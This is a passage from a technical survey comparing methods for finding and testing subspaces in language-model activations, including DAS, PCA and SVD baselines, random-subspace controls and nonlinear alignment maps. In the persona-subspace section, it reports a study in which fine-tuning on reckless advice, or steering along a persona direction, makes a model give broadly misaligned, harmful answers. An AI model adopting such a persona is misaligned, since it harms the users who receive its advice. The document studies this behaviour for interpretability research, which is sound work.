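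### CausalGym: one direction for every method

CausalGym, the benchmark from Arora and colleagues, sets k = 1 for all seven of its methods, so each uses a single direction. For the linear probe, that direction is the weight vector. For difference-in-means, it is the difference between the two class averages, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts that difference for the covariance of the activations. For k-means, it is the difference between the two cluster centers. For PCA, it is the first component, computed after centering the activations.

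The benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, each with 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs. A typical pair is "The author near the senators", followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", followed by "are". The score measures how much a swap raises the log odds of the source's next word over the base's next word. Arora and colleagues take the score at the best text position in each layer and average these scores over layers.

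They also built a control task by replacing the two correct words with arbitrary ones. For example, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give", but the inputs stay in the same two groups. Selectivity is the difference between the real and control scores, with the same selection of positions and averaging over layers. These are the averages over all tasks:

| Method | Pythia-1B: score | Selectivity | Pythia-6.9B: score | Selectivity |
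|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means | 2.13 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

PCA beats the random direction by a wide margin, so choosing a direction by its variance helps here. This may be partly because the sentences come from templates and each task varies one grammatical feature, which probably accounts for more of the variance than it would in ordinary text.

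DAS scores 5.5 times as high as PCA on Pythia-6.9B, but its selectivity is only about 1.7 times as high as PCA's and is lower than the linear probe's. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from having access to the model's outputs during training. Using the same number of dimensions doesn't give the methods equal capacity either. In Pythia-6.9B, where d = 4,096, a single DAS direction has 4,095 degrees of freedom, about ten times the number of training pairs.

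This control is weaker than one with random labels. Because the two groups of inputs stay the same, DAS can still use the real grammatical difference and only has to redirect it to new words. PCA and the probe can't adapt, because changing the words doesn't change their directions. The control measures how well a method can steer the output toward arbitrary words, but not how well it can memorize arbitrary pairs. Tanyel and Ayvaz have also re-analyzed the benchmark because DAS often has a larger effect than whole-state patching.

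### RAVEL: a different size for each method

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. If a swap gives Paris the continent of Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended. The *Iso* score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, and the *Disentangle* score is the average of the two.

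RAVEL compares the methods at their own best sizes, not at equal k. Its main experiments use Llama 2 7B, where d = 4,096. Huang and colleagues tried DAS with 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions and kept the size with the best Disentangle score on development data. For most attributes, this was one of the larger sizes. For PCA, they trained a classifier to predict the attribute from the components, with a penalty that pushed most weights toward zero, and kept the components with large enough weights. They tried four penalty strengths, and the one that kept the most components usually did best.

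Huang and colleagues list PCA as having no supervision, although they used a classifier trained on attribute labels to select its components. The labels made little difference because the selected components were mostly the first k, so the result is closer to a result for top-k SVD than to one for label-selected components. The classifier also selected components that predict the attribute, which may not be the ones that change the output.

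On entities that were not in the training data, the Disentangle scores were:

| Method | Disentangle score |
|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 |

An intervention that did nothing would score about 48. It would almost never change the target attribute, but it would leave the others intact, and the model answers 94% to 97% of these prompts correctly. PCA therefore did worse than no intervention. RAVEL doesn't test a random subspace, but one of rank 32 would probably also beat PCA, scoring near 48, because it holds less than 1% of an activation's squared length on average. DAS's lead of about 8 points over doing nothing is a better measure of its success than its 17-point lead over PCA.

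Multi-task DAS is trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others. It searches the same kind of subspace as ordinary DAS, with the same sizes to choose from. On cities, it scored 89.8 on Iso and 57.1 on Cause, compared with 51.3 and 73.0 for ordinary DAS. Changing only the training objective can therefore move these scores by tens of points.

Huang and colleagues also plotted Cause and Iso for each method at three sizes, from about 1% to about 50% of the available dimensions. Larger subspaces generally scored higher on Cause and lower on Iso. These curves come closer to a matched comparison than the main scores do, because readers can compare methods at similar sizes and see which score accounts for a difference.

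### MIB: fixed size for DAS, free size for masks

The causal-variable track of MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, makes supervision and objectives more equal across methods. It trains masks over principal components, sparse autoencoder features and neurons (here, the individual coordinates of an activation), using the same causal hypothesis as DAS and the same kind of loss. Masked PCA is therefore a version of selected components without a fixed k.

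DAS replaces 16 directions for the position of the correct answer and for the carried digit in addition, and 32 for the two variables in the sentence-completion task with names. For RAVEL's attributes, it replaces one-eighth of the dimensions of the residual stream (the running activation that each layer reads and updates). For the answer token in multiple-choice questions, it replaces half, which is 1,152 of 2,304 in Gemma-2 2B. The masks can keep any number of features. Mueller and colleagues trained them without a penalty on size, and their appendix lists the number of directions for DAS but not the mask sizes.

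ARC (Easy) is a set of grade-school science questions with four options. The results for Gemma-2 give IIA in percent:

| Method | Answer token: mean over layers | Best layer | Answer position: mean over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Masked neurons | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 |
| Masked PCA | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 |
| Masked sparse autoencoder | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 |
| Whole activation | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 |

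For the answer token, DAS has the highest mean score over layers but ranks fourth on the best layer, behind masked neurons, masked PCA and the whole activation. Patching the whole activation is certain to succeed at the last token of the final layer, because the model computes its answer directly from that activation. A mask that keeps every neuron is equivalent to patching the whole activation, and nothing in the training discourages such a mask. DAS replaces only half of the dimensions, so the best-layer score may favor masks because they can include more. Without the mask sizes, we can't tell whether masked PCA reached 98 with 20 components or with 2,000.

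The mean over layers is a better test of whether a method can separate the answer token from other information, because copying everything fails at most layers. Someone who only needs one place to control the answer might prefer the best-layer score, and could get a score of 100 without training anything.

The evidence for DAS is stronger at the answer position. With only 16 directions, DAS beats masked PCA by 12 points on the mean and by 7 on the best layer. A larger mask can copy unwanted information, but training could in principle have chosen a small one. Training a mask to keep exactly 16 components would show how much of the gap comes from size and how much from DAS's ability to mix components.

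Sample size also limits PCA. On a simpler multiple-choice task with only about 100 examples, masked PCA averaged 57 on the answer token in Gemma-2, compared with 95 for DAS. Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA found poor components because it had so little data. It may also have found too few components, because 100 activations span at most 100 dimensions, while DAS had 1,152.

Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a "skyline", or upper reference, for methods that find features without supervision. On that view, DAS is expected to lead, and the useful measurement is the gap between it and the other methods. Using the same number of dimensions, k, for every method would make that gap easier to interpret.

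None of the three benchmarks covers the whole ladder:

| Benchmark | Methods from the ladder | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | random subspace, top-k SVD, full DAS | 1 for every method |
| RAVEL | approximately top-k SVD, full DAS | the best size for each method |
| MIB | selected components, full DAS | fixed for DAS, free for masks |

Restricted DAS is missing from all three, so they can't show whether DAS gains by mixing high-variance components or by using directions outside them.

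### Which matrix to decompose

"SVD at k = 10" is an incomplete description of a baseline because the subspace also depends on the matrix. If SVD is applied to uncentered activations, the first direction often points toward the average activation. The base and source activations share that average, so swapping along this direction may change little and waste one of the k directions. Centering avoids this. Huang and colleagues also scaled every coordinate to unit variance before PCA, which changes the order of the components again.

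Another option is to decompose the differences δ = h_s − h_b between paired activations. If the two inputs in each pair are independent random draws, this gives the same principal directions as decomposing the activations' covariance matrix Σ, because the average of δδᵀ is 2Σ. Using differences helps only when the inputs in each pair share some property. For example, if both sentences in every pair have the same length, length largely cancels out of δ.

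A third option is to average the activations within each class and decompose the matrix of class averages. In the four-dimensional example, the choice of matrix alone can raise the IIA of the first singular vector from 50% to nearly 100%:

| Matrix | First singular vector | IIA at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Centered activations | first coordinate | 50% |
| Differences between pairs that share the first coordinate | second coordinate | 67% |
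| Centered averages of the "yes" and "no" classes | close to (0, 1, 1, 0)/√2 | nearly 100% |

The last row applies when there are enough examples for the first coordinate to average out. With two classes, the centered averages lie along a single direction, the difference in means.

SVD of labeled differences is therefore not unsupervised in this comparison, because researchers use labels to form the pairs or classes, even though the decomposition uses none. It still relies on less information than DAS, which also uses each swap's effect on the output. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's terms, it remains a representation-only method. "SVD with label-matched pairs" would be a more accurate name than "unsupervised SVD".

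Centering can be harmful when every difference is taken in the same direction between two classes, say from singular to plural. The average difference is then the difference between the class means, and subtracting it removes the direction that best separates them. A researcher can avoid this by skipping the centering or by including each pair in both orders, which makes the average zero.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) compared rank-10 subspaces computed from several matrices. They gave four language models the same math problems in eleven languages and measured how much of the squared length of the difference between two translations' representations fell inside each subspace. One method decomposed the eleven language averages. Another subtracted each problem's average over its translations, scaled the remainders to equal length and applied PCA. The second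 method needs to know which texts are translations of each other, but not which language each is in. Ordinary PCA, the control, used neither kind of information.

The methods were compared at the layer where the language averages captured least on a second set of problems. There, the averages captured 24.0% of the variation in R1-Distill and 32.8% in GLM, while ordinary PCA captured 26.5% and 34.6%, so labels gave no advantage in these two models. PCA on the within-problem remainders captured more than ordinary PCA in all four models. Eleven language averages give at most ten directions after centering, whereas the other methods can use more. In Qwen2.5, raising the rank of the within-problem method from 10 to 100 increased the variation it captured at one layer from 47.9% to 74.0%. A random subspace of rank 100 captured 2.8%, which matches the expected k/d for k = 100 and d = 3,584.

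Capturing a larger share of the variation didn't guarantee a better intervention. Punglia and colleagues removed parts of these subspaces while Qwen2.5 solved problems, and counted answers that were both correct and in the right language. Without intervention, 62.6% of answers met this standard. Removing one direction derived from the language averages raised the figure to 64.2%, while the rank-10 version with the highest math accuracy lowered it to 53.8%. The two settings also differed in removal strength, so rank alone may not explain the gap.

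The most informative comparison with DAS runs SVD twice at each number of dimensions k, once on centered activations and once on differences between the training pairs that DAS uses. The first run finds the directions of highest variance without using labels. The second gives SVD the same pairing information as DAS, so any remaining gap between the methods can't come from DAS having better-matched inputs.

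### Comparing at several values of k

Researchers usually choose k to suit DAS. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training DAS separately at different sizes and keeping the best result. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied how a multimodal model represents the answers to sums. Their reference was k = 32, which had done best in a preliminary search. They then chose k = 22, the smallest size they tried that kept at least 90% of the reference IIA in all four conditions. Such choices are reasonable for studying a DAS subspace, but testing SVD only at the k chosen for DAS would give DAS a tuning advantage. SVD might need 40 directions to match DAS, or it might need only 30.

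Testing all five methods at k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on avoids this. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, varied the rank of DAS in this way while studying how language models distinguish what is true in reality from what is true in, say, a painting. They found that a DAS subspace of rank 4 or less was enough to control which value the model gave. One of their baselines, a difference in means, has rank 1, so it matches DAS in dimensionality only at k = 1. SVD of paired differences would provide a baseline at the higher ranks.

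With full curves, one can also compare the k that each method needs to reach a given IIA. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses DAS for a related purpose, finding the fewest dimensions that carry the effect of a model's internal signal of correctness. If DAS reached 90% with 4 directions and SVD needed 64, the useful directions would lie within the first 64 components, but ranking components by variance would be a poor way to find them. The smallest k that works may differ from the number of dimensions the network uses. In the four-dimensional example, DAS needs only one direction even though the answer depends on two coordinates that vary independently.

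Boundless DAS makes it harder to match dimensions because it learns k during training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* explains that the method's boundaries start out soft and gradually become all-or-nothing, so the final k is known only at the end. The researcher can then run SVD and the other methods at that k, and ideally at smaller and larger values.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes raw gaps in IIA hard to average. Juan and colleagues faced this problem when they reused a DAS subspace from one condition in another, and rescaled each result so that a random subspace scored 0 and the condition's own DAS subspace scored 1. The same formula can place SVD between the two:

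(IIA of SVD − IIA of random subspace) / (IIA of DAS − IIA of random subspace).

If SVD scores 40%, a random subspace 10% and DAS 70% at the same k, SVD recovers half of DAS's gain over the random subspace. This ratio becomes unstable when DAS barely beats the random subspace, so the raw scores should accompany it.

IIA measures whether a subspace can change the output, but not whether the model depends on it. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) also tests dependence. It scrambles the DAS subspace by replacing an activation's coordinates there with those from randomly chosen inputs, then compares the resulting accuracy with that from scrambling a random subspace of equal rank. This test would probably favor top-k SVD over DAS, because scrambling the directions of greatest variance changes the activation much more. An SVD subspace could therefore have lower IIA than a DAS subspace at the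 same k but reduce accuracy more when scrambled.

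## What should a random subspace control match?

When a random subspace is the control for scrambling or any other intervention, the two interventions can change the activations by different amounts as well as in different directions. Either difference could explain why one affects the output more. Matching only the rank does not remove the difference in size.

### Drawing the control

The usual control is a random subspace of the same rank k in the same d dimensions:

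1. Fill a d × k matrix with independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. Orthonormalize the columns, for example with a QR decomposition, and call the result R.
3. Place R at the same layers and token positions as P, the subspace under test.
4. Run the same operation on the same inputs with R instead of P. A removal, for example, becomes h → h − RRᵀh.

Drawing the matrix entries independently from a standard normal distribution makes every k-dimensional subspace equally likely, because the distribution has no preferred direction. Drawing them uniformly between 0 and 1 would favor one direction, because in high dimensions every column would lie about 30 degrees from the vector of all ones. If the network trains while the operation is in place, the control needs its own training run with the same settings.

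If P has a larger effect than R, the researcher can rule out the possibility that disturbing any k directions at that point would have had the same effect. The comparison doesn't account for the search that produced P, because R isn't fitted to anything. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) trained DAS on a layer with random weights and still found a subspace with a strong effect.

### Equal rank, unequal size

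By the k/d rule derived earlier, a random rank-4 subspace holds on average 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of the squared length of a 5,120-dimensional activation. Learned subspaces usually hold much more. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fitted one direction to a score in each of five text representations. The fitted directions held 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, while random directions averaged 0.049% to 0.259%. In every representation, the fitted direction held more than any of 500 random ones.

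Removing a direction that holds 3% of an activation's squared length changes the activation about 12 times as much as removing one that holds 1/5,120 of it, because the size of the change is proportional to the square root of the share removed.

This difference affects the conclusion of an experiment by Punglia and colleagues. They trained a probe to tell eleven languages apart, then removed a rank-10 language subspace from the activations without retraining the probe. In three of four models, its accuracy fell to between 24% and 36%. Removing a random rank-10 subspace left accuracy at 100%, but removing the first ten principal components, computed without language labels, also reduced it substantially in the same three models. On its own, the random control would suggest that the language subspace is special, because it is too weak to show that removing other high-variance directions could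 also disrupt the probe.

### The persona-subspace case

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a matched-rank control. The paper studies *emergent misalignment*, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 5,120-dimensional activations.

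Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Singular vectors of the activation differences gave a subspace of rank at most 4 at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf removed these subspaces from every activation throughout fine-tuning and stopped removing them before testing.

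Removing the subspace reduced the fine-tuned model's rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero in 2,100 answers. As a control, removing a random subspace of equal rank at the same three layers, using the same removal step, left the rate at 27.5%. The pattern across questions also barely changed, which is evidence against the control having a weaker version of the same effect.

Nadaf states two limits of this control. The first is that it doesn't match *usage*, the share of the activation that lies in the removed subspace. The random subspace holds about 0.08% of the squared length, and Nadaf writes that the persona subspace holds much more. The evidence is a check made before the experiment. Nadaf would have switched to a different main experiment if the median projection onto every persona direction, at every layer, had been below 5% of the activation scale. Passing the check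 means that at least one direction reached 5% at some layer, which is about 0.25% of the squared length, or roughly 13 times what a single random direction holds. The result could therefore mean that these particular directions matter, or that removing any directions with similarly high usage would have had a similar effect.

The second limit is that Nadaf drew only one random subspace and reused it for all three training seeds. This is a smaller problem here because other draws would hold almost as little of a given activation. Only about one rank-4 draw in a thousand would hold more than 0.36% of its squared length. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which repeated a random control with eight more seeds, considers one draw adequate when the control stays close to the baseline. More draws of the same kind would not fix the mismatch in usage.

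A second experiment avoids that mismatch. Nadaf added a persona direction to the activations of the original model, without any fine-tuning, and compared it with a random vector of the same length. At a strength of 30% of a typical activation's length, the persona direction made 45.4% of answers misaligned, while the random vector made none misaligned. The size of the change can't explain this difference. The experiment shows that the direction can produce misalignment, but not that misalignment from fine-tuning depends on it, which was the claim behind the removal experiment.

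Random controls can also have effects. When Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along a rank-8 persona subspace, a log-probability measure of misalignment fell by 0.541. The same restriction on a random subspace lowered it by 0.149, so more than a quarter of the effect may have come from restricting any subspace.

### Four stronger controls

A stronger control matches the size of the intervention or draws its directions from the part of the space where activations vary:

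| Control | How to draw it | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched intercepted variance | random subspaces with the same rank and the same share of the variance as P | any k directions with this much variance would do |
| Matched norm of the change | a random direction, with the change rescaled to the same length | any change of this size would do |
| Covariance-drawn | random weighted sums of centered activations, orthonormalized | typical directions of variation would do |
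| Within the top m components | V_m Q, where Q is a random m × k matrix with orthonormal columns | any directions of high variance would do |

**Matched intercepted variance.** One way to draw this control is to orthonormalize the columns of Σ^(t/2)G, where Σ is the activation covariance matrix, G is a d × k Gaussian matrix and t is a tunable parameter. Setting t = 0 gives the ordinary random subspace. Raising t tilts the draw toward high-variance directions, and for very large t it approaches top-k SVD. The researcher chooses t so that the draws intercept the same share of the variance as P, on average.

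The quantity to match depends on the operation. A swap changes the activation by the part of h_s − h_b inside the subspace, so the control should match the share of those differences that lies inside it. A removal also deletes the part of the average activation inside the subspace, so the control should match the share of the activation's full squared length.

This control is too strict when the subspace is important partly because the network uses it heavily. A feature that strongly affects the output may have high variance for that reason, and other directions with equally high variance probably carry other things the network needs. Removing those directions could do as much damage as removing P, even if P has a specific role. The researcher therefore has to compare the effect on a specific outcome as well as the total damage.

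In the persona experiment, even the misalignment rate might not be specific enough. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent, so a control that made the model incoherent would push the rate toward zero. This happened in the injection experiment at a higher strength, where only 4.7% of answers were still coherent and the overall misalignment rate fell to 5.4%, although 87.4% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Researchers using a usage-matched control would therefore need to report coherence as well. Coherence rose from 86 to 96 out of 100 when the persona subspace was removed during fine-tuning, so incoherence doesn't explain that result.

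*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) applied a usage-matched control to sparse autoencoder features. The study switched off 26 features associated with a model correcting itself after researchers steered its activations. Each control set contained 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the selected ones. Switching off the selected features lowered the rate of self-correction from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off the control features gave a rate of 4.2%, which was not a statistically significant rise. The two interventions had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempt, which suggests they were about equally disruptive.

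**Matched norm of the change.** This control suits operations that add a vector, because the researcher can add a random vector of the same length. In *DV-Lens*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of it to edits of a model's weights. They edited columns of the weight matrices that affect a chosen fact to suppress the answer, promote another, or do both. For the control, they edited the same number of other columns of similar length, along random directions. They rescaled each control edit to the size of the original edit and discarded cases where the sizes differed by more than 2.5%.

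Averaged over 144 combinations of edit type, location and number of columns, the targeted edits succeeded 30.82% of the time and the random ones 3.13%. The size of the edits can't explain this tenfold difference. However, the control changed both the columns and the direction, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The comparison also uses only one random draw, and it favors the targeted edits because Cui and colleagues chose the edit strength that worked best for those edits and used it for the control too.

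Matching the norm works less well for removals. Suppose P holds 3% of an activation's squared length and a random rank-4 subspace holds 0.08%. To make an equally large change, the control would have to subtract about six times the activation's component in the random subspace, which would leave that component with the opposite sign and about five times its original size. This would no longer be a removal, and it might do damage by creating activations that the network never normally produces.

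Equal length doesn't guarantee equal disruption either. When Nadaf raised the injection strength to 50% of a typical activation's length, injecting the persona direction left 4.7% of answers coherent, while injecting the random vector left 86.9% coherent.

**Covariance-drawn directions** are the columns of XᵀG, where the rows of X are the centered activations. They are random weighted sums of activations, and their covariance is proportional to Σ, which is the t = 1 case of the earlier formula. If the variance is spread evenly over 50 of 5,120 dimensions, a covariance-drawn direction holds 2% of it, while an ordinary random direction holds 0.02% on average. The share depends on the data, so it may still be well above or below that of P.

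Cui and colleagues used a related control to describe directions rather than intervene on them. They compared their directions with Gaussian ones matched in dimension, norm and treatment of covariance. In all 21 models, the effects of their directions were concentrated on fewer vocabulary items, on average, than those of the Gaussian directions. That result rules out some artifacts of the method but isn't evidence about the models' behavior.

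A random subspace control can draw its **directions from within the top principal components**, which makes it the untrained counterpart of restricted DAS from the previous section. If the first 256 components of a 4,096-dimensional activation hold 90% of the variance, a random rank-16 subspace within them holds 5.6% of the variance on average, compared with 0.39% for one drawn from the full space.

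The control becomes too strict if m is small, because it then contains much of P, which it is supposed to exclude. When P lies entirely within the top m components, a random rank-k subspace of those components overlaps with it by k/m on average. With k = 16, the overlap is 6% for m = 256 but 50% for m = 32. Removing P from the top components before drawing the control avoids this overlap. The same step helps with covariance-drawn directions, which can also be close to P.

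### Random deletion in amnesic probing

The random control for removing directions goes back to Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. To delete a property from BERT's activations, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until no new classifier did appreciably better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). The control deleted the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word:

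| Property deleted | Directions deleted | Share of 768 | Accuracy before | After random deletion | After targeted deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 96% | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 76% | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 34% | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Named entities | 133 | 17% | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 5% | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
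| Phrase ends | 22 | 3% | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses the first four properties to predict words, but find no evidence that it uses phrase boundaries at this layer. The evidence is strongest for part-of-speech tags. Deleting 264 random directions lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while deleting the directions for coarse tags lowered it by 32.2. For dependency labels, random deletion caused 94% as large a drop as deleting the label directions, which leaves little room to detect an effect specific to those labels.

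A second experiment hid the word to be predicted. For dependency labels, the nominal number of directions removed was 820, more than the number of dimensions in BERT's activations. Targeted and random deletion both left an accuracy of 4.67%. When a removal deletes the whole space, no other subspace has the same rank, so a random control can't provide a comparison.

The random control also can't show whether the deleted directions carried only the target property. To test this, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy returned to 97.26% for coarse tags but only to 73.78% for dependency labels, so deleting the dependency directions had probably removed other information too.

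*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two removal methods that are more precise. With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of three cases. This never happened with mean projection, which removes differences between class averages, or with LEACE, which removes all linear information about a label while changing the activations as little as possible. That counts in favor of the newer methods, but their random control is also easier to beat. For a property with 12 labels, LEACE removes at most 11 directions. Deleting 11 random directions from BERT would probably do almost nothing, since deleting 22 lowered performance by only 0.14 points in Elazar and colleagues' experiment. Precise removal methods therefore need a control matched on variance or norm more than INLP does.

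Averages can also hide large differences between random draws. When *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only three random directions and discarded the rest, accuracy ranged across draws from the original model's level to far below it, so a single draw could mislead.

### Chance levels for comparing two subspaces

Researchers also use random subspaces to judge whether two learned subspaces are similar. If Q_A and Q_B are orthonormal bases of rank k, their *principal angles* θ₁, …, θ_k satisfy

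cos θ_i = σ_i(Q_AᵀQ_B),

where σ_i is the i-th singular value. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and if all the angles are 90°, the subspaces are orthogonal.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compared the subspace used by a probe for the correct answer with the subspace used by a probe for the model's own answer. In roughly 4,000 dimensions, random subspaces of the same low rank had a mean principal angle of about 88.7°, averaged over 100 draws. The two learned subspaces were 60° to 80° apart in the middle layers and close to 90° in the later ones, where they were almost as far apart as random subspaces.

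The 88.7° baseline applies only to these ranks and dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random subspaces of rank 16 have a mean angle of about 87°, and two of rank 256 have a mean angle of about 78°. The smallest angle between the rank-256 subspaces is only about 61°, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of shared structure.

Simulation gives the right baseline for any case. The researcher draws many pairs of random subspaces with the same ranks and dimensions as the learned ones, computes the same summary of the angles for each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the chance band. The summary has to be the same because the smallest angle is much lower than the mean angle even for random subspaces.

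*Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) uses a simpler bound, a low percentile of the angles between a fixed subspace and single random vectors. This works for testing whether one direction lies near a subspace, but for two subspaces of rank 256 in 4,096 dimensions, the 5th percentile would be about 74°, and roughly a third of the principal angles between unrelated subspaces would fall below it.

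The angles between two subspaces also don't account for how the activations vary. Park and colleagues projected the same activations onto their two subspaces and compared the results with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores were between 0.4 and 0.8 even in layers where the angles were close to 90°, while comparisons with random subspaces gave about 0.2 or less. Two orthogonal subspaces can carry similar information if the activations' coordinates in them are correlated.

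Beating a random baseline by a wide margin may also be weak evidence of what a subspace represents. Nadaf extracted persona subspaces separately from prompts about medicine, finance, sports and code. Their average overlap was 0.513, or 657 times the chance level of k/d = 0.00078. But writing-style subspaces extracted the same way overlapped even more, at 0.801. The four persona subspaces are therefore related, but high overlap isn't specific to personas.

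Processing the data can also raise the chance level. Nadaf measured how similarly fine-tuning had shifted the activations of three misaligned models, after removing a component common to all three. The similarity was 0.90, and the chance level for unrelated directions in 5,120 dimensions is about 0.014. But the same procedure gave 0.11 on randomly generated fine-tuning updates, because removing a common component leaves correlated remainders even when the models share nothing else. The appropriate baseline was therefore 0.11, which is about eight times the chance level for unrelated directions but still far below 0.90.

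## What happens when the alignment map may be nonlinear?

A random subspace is a reasonable control when a method only chooses which directions to replace. A method with a nonlinear alignment map can also bend the activation space first, which gives it far more freedom at the same k. To extend DAS in this way, one replaces its rotation with any invertible function φ:

1. Compute φ(h_b) and φ(h_s).
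2. Overwrite k coordinates of φ(h_b) with the same coordinates of φ(h_s).
3. Apply φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation, and let the network continue from there.

Setting φ(h) = Rh gives standard DAS. Because φ is invertible, swapping no coordinates always gives h_b and swapping all d gives h_s, so the choice of φ matters only when some but not all coordinates are swapped. Geiger and colleagues point out that a rotation may give imperfect IIA when a variable lies on a curved surface within the activation space. An invertible neural network might then be more suitable, though harder to train.

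To see the risk, suppose that an activation has two coordinates, x and y, each +1 or −1, and that the rest of the network answers "same" if xy is positive and "different" otherwise. The hypothesis is that this layer already stores whether x and y match, which is false because the network compares them later. If the hypothesis were true, swapping the stored value from the source into the base would make the network give the source's answer. At k = 1, the best linear direction produces that answer for 12 of the 16 combinations of base and source, an IIA of 75%.

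Now let φ leave (x, y) unchanged when x is zero or positive, and map it to (x, −y) when x is negative, so the second coordinate of φ(h) is xy. With (1, 1) as the base and (−1, 1) as the source, φ gives (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Replacing the base's second coordinate with the source's gives (1, −1). φ⁻¹ leaves this unchanged, and the network outputs "different", as predicted. All 16 base-source pairs give the predicted output, so IIA is 100% at the same k, but φ itself compares x and y, as a quadratic probe can.

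### Three families of maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compared three kinds of alignment map:

- **Identity:** φ(h) = h, so the intervention swaps individual neurons. A greedy search adds one neuron at a time to each variable's set, choosing the neurons that most reduce the loss.
- **Orthogonal:** φ(h) = Rh, as in standard DAS.
- **Reversible residual network (RevNet):** a stack of invertible nonlinear layers, with adjustable depth and width.

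A RevNet layer splits its input into halves a and b and computes

a′ = a + F(b), b′ = b + G(a′),

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtraction recovers the input: b = b′ − G(a′), then a = a′ − F(b). F and G don't have to be invertible themselves, so the researcher can make them as wide as desired. A rotation of a 16-dimensional activation has 120 degrees of freedom. Ten RevNet layers have 5,600 parameters if F and G each have one hidden layer of 16 units.

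### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that some invertible map will perfectly align any network with any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

1. One could list all possible inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation that makes it the clear winner. No real input has to produce that activation.
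4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Most of these assumptions are mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability one, ignoring rounding. The third can fail when a model has a large vocabulary, because some tokens may never be the most likely output.

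For a single variable at a single layer, the proof works roughly like this:

1. On activations that real inputs produce, choose φ so that each coordinate on its own identifies the input. There are enough real numbers to give every input a unique code in every coordinate.
2. Swap the variable's coordinate. The result combines the source's code in that coordinate with the base's code in the others. No real input produces this mixture, so the value of φ⁻¹ there is still open.
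3. The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out the algorithm's prediction. Let φ⁻¹ send the mixture to an activation that produces this answer. Infinitely many activations do, so each mixture can have its own, and φ stays invertible.

Suppose inputs A and B have the codes (0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2). Replacing A's first coordinate with B's gives (0.2, 0.1). This code identifies B as the source and A as the base, so φ⁻¹ can act as a lookup table and return an activation that makes the network answer "True". The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the activation into an answer.

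This construction needs just one coordinate per variable, so matching methods at k = 1 doesn't rule it out. The fifth assumption is necessary because φ⁻¹(φ(h)) = h in a run without a swap, so φ has no effect there. If the network gets such a run wrong, no alignment map can correct it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover untrained networks that fail the task, and the evidence about them comes from experiments.

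### Small networks

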